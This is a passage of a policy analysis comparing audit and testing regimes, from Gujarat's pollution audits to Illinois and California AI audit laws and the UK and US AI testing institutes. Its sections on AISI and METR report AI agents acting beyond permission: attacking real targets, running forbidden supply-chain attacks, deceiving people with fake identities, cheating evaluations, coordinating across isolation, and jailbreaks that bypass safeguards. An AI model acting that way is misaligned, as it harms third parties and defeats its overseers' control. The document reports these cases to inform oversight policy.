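The researchers attribute this result to the random choice of targets rather than to government inspection itself. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Using a model of the regulator's behaviour, Duflo and colleagues estimated that half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The extra random visits often went to plants whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) calculated that the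 average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on their model being right, because they did not compare the two in an experiment. They also found that the regulator's choices were valuable even though it knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

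It may seem odd that random checks worked so well in the first experiment and so badly in the second. The first experiment checked the auditors, and an auditor who invents figures usually does so many times. If an auditor falsifies *k* readings and each has a 20% chance of a recheck, then

*chance that at least one is rechecked = 1 − 0.8ᵏ.*

The chance of being caught is 20% for one false reading but 89% for ten. A moderately dirty plant, by contrast, had little to fear from a random inspection even if the inspector found the violation. A government laboratory can use both methods, choosing targets by judgement when it looks for dangerous products and at random when it checks other people's reports.

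### Boeing's own staff as certifiers

American aviation law goes further than Gujarat's old system, because it lets a manufacturer's employees do certification work for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of this work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings. Boeing revised the software, but when FAA pilots tested the repair in a simulator in June 2019, they found that a failing microprocessor could also push the nose down and that pilots might not recover quickly enough. Boeing had to change the system again, and US airlines did not fly the aircraft again until December 2020. The simulator test shows that a regulator can find a dangerous fault with its own tests after the manufacturer has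 worked on the repair for months. It does not show what routine checks would catch, because the FAA had a strong incentive to be thorough after two crashes.

### Illinois and California compared with Gujarat

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

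California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI audit laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The table compares both versions of Gujarat's system with the Illinois law and California's SB 813. The Illinois provisions come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the California provisions come from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

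| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Plant | Random draw | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | Plant | Central fund, flat fee | Developer | Developer, at market rates |
| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody, as a rule | Colleges, 20% of readings | The law names nobody | The law names nobody |
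| What can a bad report cost the company? | Fine or closure | Fine or closure | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No penalty in this law |
| What can false reporting cost the auditor? | Certification | Certification, and some pay in year two | No penalty in this law | State designation |

In the first three rows, both American laws are closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. Both forbid a developer from making payment depend on the audit's result, and Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still decides whom to hire next year, so these audits are not independent in the sense used here.

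The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework and public reports, but does not have to test a model. It could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework without finding out whether the safeguards worked. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, were supposed to measure the pollution.

The law gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. These limits protect trade secrets and sensitive security information, but would make the audit harder to reconstruct later.

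The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask to see the report, but the law allows redactions in that copy too. The developer must keep the full report and say what kind of information it removed. A state tester checking the audit would need the full report, because a redacted passage may contain the test result that needs repeating.

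The law has some safeguards that Gujarat's old system lacked. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, describe its methods and any material failure to comply, and have the lead auditor sign the results. The public can read at least part of the report. But only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, so whether an honest audit leads to those penalties still depends on that office's willingness to sue.

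California's SB 813 makes even less use of auditors. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating verification organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds for removal include false statements in audit reports and conflicts of interest. But no developer has to hire one of these organizations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have had a commission set a minimum compliance standard and a more advanced safety standard. The final law has no such commission.

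Developers may still want an audit for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under one of the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This encourages companies to get audited, but it also gives them another reason to shop for a lenient auditor, because a favourable report becomes more valuable to them.

In Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act and its successor, the FRONTIER Act, propose licensed verification bodies. Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing alone will not make auditors honest. Auditors there could lose their licences, but false reports were still common.

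### Access by invitation

Voluntary arrangements can give outsiders better access than these laws do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

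An outside tester could not have established this using OpenAI's public products. METR also published findings embarrassing to the company, so access by invitation does not have to produce a flattering report. But OpenAI chose to let METR in. Because companies choose which incidents outsiders investigate, the published investigations may be a poor guide to incidents no outsider has seen.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators more regular access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to working with embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can learn how its systems operate and see models before release, which an annual visitor may never be able to do.

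Long contact can also make evaluators less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in their own study the same auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed. For embedded evaluators, the main safeguards would be pay from a source the company does not control and a right to report to the government. A company can also abandon a pledge whenever it wants.

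The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has the same weakness. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company could dismiss a strict auditor without breaking the law.

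### How much the state would have to recheck

Private auditors can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies than government agencies can, especially if developers pay market rates, and they can expand without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. Gujarat's Board could not have made thorough measurements at 20,000 plants every year. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than factories in Gujarat, but each may release many versions of its models, and a single public laboratory could easily fall behind in testing them.

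The audit laws take little advantage of this speed. Illinois requires one audit a year, and the developer may have replaced the model before the report comes out. To keep up, a law would have to require a new check whenever a model or its safeguards changed substantially.

Random rechecks by the state could keep private auditors honest at a fraction of the cost of testing everything. Because there are so few developers, it would be better to recheck a fifth of the test results in every audit than to recheck one audit in five. If the state picked one audit in five, an auditor with a single client would have an 80% chance of escaping any check that year. With a fifth of the results rechecked in every audit, an auditor who had falsified many results in one report would probably have at least one of them rechecked.

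Engineering colleges did this work for Gujarat's regulator, so it did not need its own laboratory. The colleges had experience auditing more heavily polluting plants, and the rules barred them from auditing the plants in the study, so they had no business with those plants to lose. In frontier AI, few organizations have both the skill and that degree of independence, and outside evaluators such as METR depend on the companies for access. A small state laboratory could fill this role if the law entitled it to test the same version of a model as the auditor, with the same tools.

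But like confirmatory tests on cars, these rechecks would detect false reports, though not bad methods, so the state would also have to run some tests of its own.

A disagreement between the state and an auditor would not prove the auditor dishonest, because the state's team may be better at eliciting a model's capabilities. The Gujarat experiment dealt with ordinary measurement error by scoring auditors on many readings. An AI regulator could similarly compare how often each auditor's results were more favourable to the company than the state's.

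Random assignment would also need some adjustment. AI auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, and replacing them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex. The developer would still not choose the auditor.

Illinois already has a way to pay for such a system. Its emergency management agency must charge each large developer a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend that charge to cover auditors' fees and rechecks, but it would also have to stop developers from choosing their own auditors and give the state the unredacted reports.

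## The UK AI Security Institute: access and skill without legal powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. It renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, according to a note on the institute's older publications. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release.

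### Money, staff and access

In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. Its budget is almost six times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

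These figures are partial evidence against the argument by Brundage and colleagues that governments struggle to recruit specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government even though it pays less than the private sector. But those staff must cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, attempts by models to evade human control, and several other subjects.

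AISI gets models by agreement with AI companies. The think tank CEPA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those that have agreed to share models before release. This cooperation can give AISI far more than the ordinary user's access that most outside evaluators get. In July 2026, for example, AISI published early lessons from attacking the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models.

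### How a pre-release test runs

A test begins when a company gives AISI access to an unreleased model. The company may provide an unfinished snapshot, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so a finding may not apply to the released version.

To measure a dangerous ability, testers usually need the company to switch off safeguards that would block the attempt. In hacking tests, the model first tries short challenges in which it must find a hidden piece of data. It then works on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that it must break into over many steps without help. Because each attempt costs money, testers cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has found that raising the cap changes the measured ability, so a low cap can make a capable model look weak.

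To test safeguards, specialists leave the protections on, try to get the model to help with forbidden requests, and record how much work it takes. Tests of behaviour put the model in a simulated job to see whether it does anything unauthorised. In all of these tests, staff also need to read the model's working transcript, since a score alone can mislead. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

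AISI then gives its findings to the company, which decides what to change. The findings also inform AISI's work with national security partners and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI publishes articles and technical reports on only some of its tests, and it releases much of its testing software, including a widely used framework called Inspect. Companies mention some of AISI's findings in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The published record does not show how often companies left a fault in place after AISI reported it to them.

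### From 3 attempts in 10 to 12 in 12

AISI's best-known test of 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous for general release. The model had to take over a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

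A 30% success rate is more serious if an attacker can try again. In five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But on a real network, each failure might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access.

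CEPA left out that caution when it wrote that AISI had warned Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the April version of Mythos had failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. AISI declined to draw a conclusion from the failure because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos solved both simulations in May. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced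 that two such models had solved it.

| Simulation | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
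| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise from 3 to 6 out of 10, but not the gap between the OpenAI models on Zero Energy. Zero Energy was much better protected than the earlier networks, and its designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

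AISI made a mistake in building the network, which let the models start closer to their target than intended. This weakens the claim that the models could break into such a network from outside. It matters less for the comparison between models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. No security team was watching the network either, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons.

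The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, responded by telling British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. So AISI's results can lead to action even though AISI has no legal power over AI companies, because the government can warn the likely victims.

### The test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went beyond the exercise and took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The other five models apparently took none, so the average of 8% of runs understates the problem for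 these two.

Neither model was on sale in the configuration that AISI tested, so ordinary customers might not see the same behaviour. But the actions were real, so nobody can dismiss them as the product of an artificial environment. An agent may still have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

AISI described this as the sort of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". But the evaluation AISI had set up was not fully controlled, because the agents could act against outsiders. AISI published an incident report, changed the security of its testing systems, and in October examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. A laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to measure its abilities can itself cause the harm it is looking for, a risk that did not arise in public testing of cars or blood samples. By the time of the Zero Energy tests, AISI was running the models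 without internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks

AISI's next major finding concerned the same type of misconduct, this time in a simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a security task and recorded whether it launched supply-chain attacks outside the permitted area. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the test.

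GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly, the model still completed attacks on forbidden targets, but only occasionally. AISI's original wording may therefore account for some of the 29.2%.

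GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably no human had answered. Although a company could fairly say that a real supervisor would have refused, businesses also use automated replies, and a model that accepts one as permission to attack is hard to supervise.

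AISI's main doubt was whether the model had recognised the simulation. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests in order to pass them, so the results clearly understated the cars' emissions. An AI model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may attack more freely because it thinks nothing is at stake, so the results could err in either direction. Models can realistically form this suspicion. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own platform, and the agent worked out which organisation was running it despite countermeasures.

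If all three models were tested in the same simulation, the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages, although a newer model may also be better at recognising a simulation. A finding that a model did something "more often than its predecessor" would be easier to defend in court than a finding that it did so "in 29.2% of cases", but few safety rules set their limits by comparing models.

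### What companies changed

AISI has improved products before their release. It found more than a dozen weaknesses related to biological weapons in OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025, according to CEPA. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had dealt with many vulnerabilities AISI had found. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also list several vulnerabilities found by AISI.

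The companies had good reason to look for these weaknesses themselves but had either missed them or not yet repaired them, so in that sense AISI corrected their judgement. But it did so privately, before the companies had told the public that the models were safe, so no public assurance was discredited as Volkswagen's was. None of these accounts mentions a company cancelling or delaying a release because of AISI. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when AISI published its findings on September 28. OpenAI could reply that its public version had safeguards designed to block the behaviour, and AISI acknowledged this.

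Fixing the known weaknesses does not mean that few remain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A law that banned any model with a vulnerability would therefore ban them all. The report also measured how much effort experts needed to defeat a model's safeguards, which is more useful. For certain kinds of malicious request, that effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Legislators could require a minimum level of effort, though the result would still depend on the experts' skill.

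### Washington asks to go first

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without letting AISI test it. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

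Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

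If a model can find security holes in government computers, it makes sense to look for them before more people have the model, as the Americans reasoned. But AISI was a close ally's laboratory, and a delay of a few weeks can use up the whole period before release, leaving AISI to test a product already on sale.

The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph article summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan announced on October 12 that AISI would keep its access. Asked in an interview how long that would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report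 and the Telegraph's. It was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI evidently still cooperates, since AISI could hardly have run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards unless the company had agreed. But an informal request from a foreign government had been enough to put the arrangement in doubt. Britain had no legal means to counter it, so ministers had to lobby to recover access.

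Even under a longer ban, AISI could have tested any model that a company sells to the public, and it would have needed nobody's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 AISI estimated that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. That gap roughly indicates how far behind AISI would fall in judging what AI can do. But AISI would learn little from open-weight models about a particular closed model's safeguards or behaviour, which a regulator would need to understand.

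### Should Parliament give it powers?

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The case for legislating on frontier models rests partly on that month's events. A company with a legal duty to provide a model for testing would break British law if it stopped because its home government asked or because it disliked the last set of results. A statute could also let an official hold back a model until the company had fixed a serious fault found in testing.

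However, a British law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. The natural way to enforce a right of access is to make it a condition of sale, as EPA does with its certificates for new cars. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so it had no British sales of the model to lose. For other models, an American company caught between two governments might release its product in Britain later. EPA had power over Volkswagen because the company badly wanted to sell cars in America, and Britain's market is much smaller.

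AISI is not asking for the power to impose rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. It also notes that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Voluntary cooperation is valuable at that stage because a law about products would not reach a model that exists only inside the company, and a company facing a regulator might hand over only what the statute lists. Legal powers also do not guarantee honesty, since Volkswagen's employees spent over a year misleading officials who had far greater powers than AISI.

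But supporters of the voluntary model probably give it too much credit. CAISI's agreements with companies are also voluntary, yet the system cards that list AISI's discoveries mention none from CAISI. Money, staff and freedom to publish must explain much of the difference. Companies would also still want AISI's testing under a statute, because it is free and done by specialists who know about threats that governments keep secret.

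Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, whom the national accreditation service could certify. Certificates alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so AISI would probably have to recheck some of the results, and it would still need early access to the models to do so.

Parliament could also keep AISI as a laboratory and give the powers to another body. The regulator that the Joint Committee wants could act on AISI's findings, as FDA did on the cancer laboratory's. Companies would probably become more guarded with AISI if its findings might reach the regulator. To limit that effect, the law could have AISI report only serious faults that a company had failed to fix by a deadline. Computer security researchers similarly give software makers time to repair a flaw before publishing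 it, and AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards.

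## The United States: a testing centre beside the decisions

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which no British official could have done. But CAISI, the government's laboratory for frontier models, apparently had little say in the decision, and the government published no test results to justify it.

### A small laboratory in the Commerce Department

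The Biden administration founded the centre, which is part of NIST, as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary in Trump's second term, renamed it CAISI.

The centre cannot require developers to provide models, so it depends on agreements with five of them. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. On paper, this access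 is about as good as AISI's.

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the year's funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years. The same difference explains why some journalists describe AISI's budget as six times the centre's and others as eight times. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the centre can plan on, since the loan will run out.

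AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. But Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

### Testing DeepSeek in public

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the company's models.

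The testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
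- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Such language gives readers reason to doubt the tests, even if the measurements are sound. The cost result also covers only one American model, so it does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

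CAISI's safeguard results don't account for any filters that a developer adds to its own service, because CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own servers. CAISI warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, that tests of the developers' services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Its method is suited to assessing the risk to a business that downloads the model, but it could overstate the risk to someone who uses the developer's app.

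A second DeepSeek evaluation is more relevant to enforcement, because it contradicted the developer's figures. DeepSeek's results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The centre had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones on which the model did badly. Two of the benchmarks used tasks unlikely to be in DeepSeek's training data. The testers also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that their copy of the model worked properly.

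To combine the benchmarks, the centre used a method from school testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

*chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).*

The published scores are θ rescaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

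CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. That result did not fit Lutnick's message, which is some evidence that political pressure did not determine the findings.

Neither evaluation led to a sanction, because DeepSeek had broken no American safety rule. But they show that the centre could test a developer's claim and publicly contradict it. Publishing a damaging result about an American company would be harder, because the centre needs that company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

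### Control shifts towards the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Unlike Astin, whom a Commerce Secretary removed in 1953 over a test result, Burns had hardly any time to produce one before his removal.

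His successor, Chris Fall, announced the three new agreements in May. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

Trump signed that order on June 2. The following week the Journal, again relying on unnamed people, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI. A White House spokeswoman responded to the report by saying that the whole administration was working closely together, which neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Senator Ted Budd (2026) raised the reports in a letter in June, and Representative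 Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the halt.

The halt was only partial. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, and the centre later published an evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which it found was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. The GLM-5.2 report also included hacking scores for three American models with some of their safeguards switched off. So the centre could still publish some results about American models, at least for comparison with Chinese ones.

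Fall left after a few months. He resigned, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), but Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted him. The head of NIST became acting director.

By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12 CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the summary, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent,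 but neither establishes that a formal transfer took place.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The second argument has some force, because the people who decided what to do about Fable 5 were mostly in or near the White House. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI still publishes findings that embarrass companies. But AISI's staff do not appear to need political clearance for each finding. If CAISSI's staff do, its closeness to the president will not help outsiders judge a model.

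### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that make it suitable for public use. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way round some of these safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

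On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company then disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' citizenship.

The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which Congress designed mainly to stop sensitive goods and technical information from leaving the country. Under the "deemed exports" doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that these powers are an awkward fit for a model that stays on American servers while customers abroad send it questions and receive answers. It is unsettled whether that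 access is an export.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, gave the same results (9to5Google). The company also argued that perfect protection against jailbreaks does not seem possible at present, and that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

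AISI's finding that every system it had tested was vulnerable supports this last argument. The company that called the technique harmless had a strong interest in saying so, but its claim was specific enough for someone else to check.

On June 26 Lutnick let approved American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

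### What the government's testers checked

Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic's statement does not break down the hours, so the government's share could have been small.

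CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, according to Transformer, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. He met Anthropic and administration officials the Monday after the order. Transformer still concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence, and that a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome.

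Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that CAISI's researchers did further testing after the order. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. But the government did not publish what the testers had tried, what they had found, or what result would have kept Fable 5 off the market. The lifting of the controls after a narrow repair is consistent both with Anthropic's view that the problem was minor and with pressure from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, who, according to Transformer, urged the Commerce Department to reopen access.

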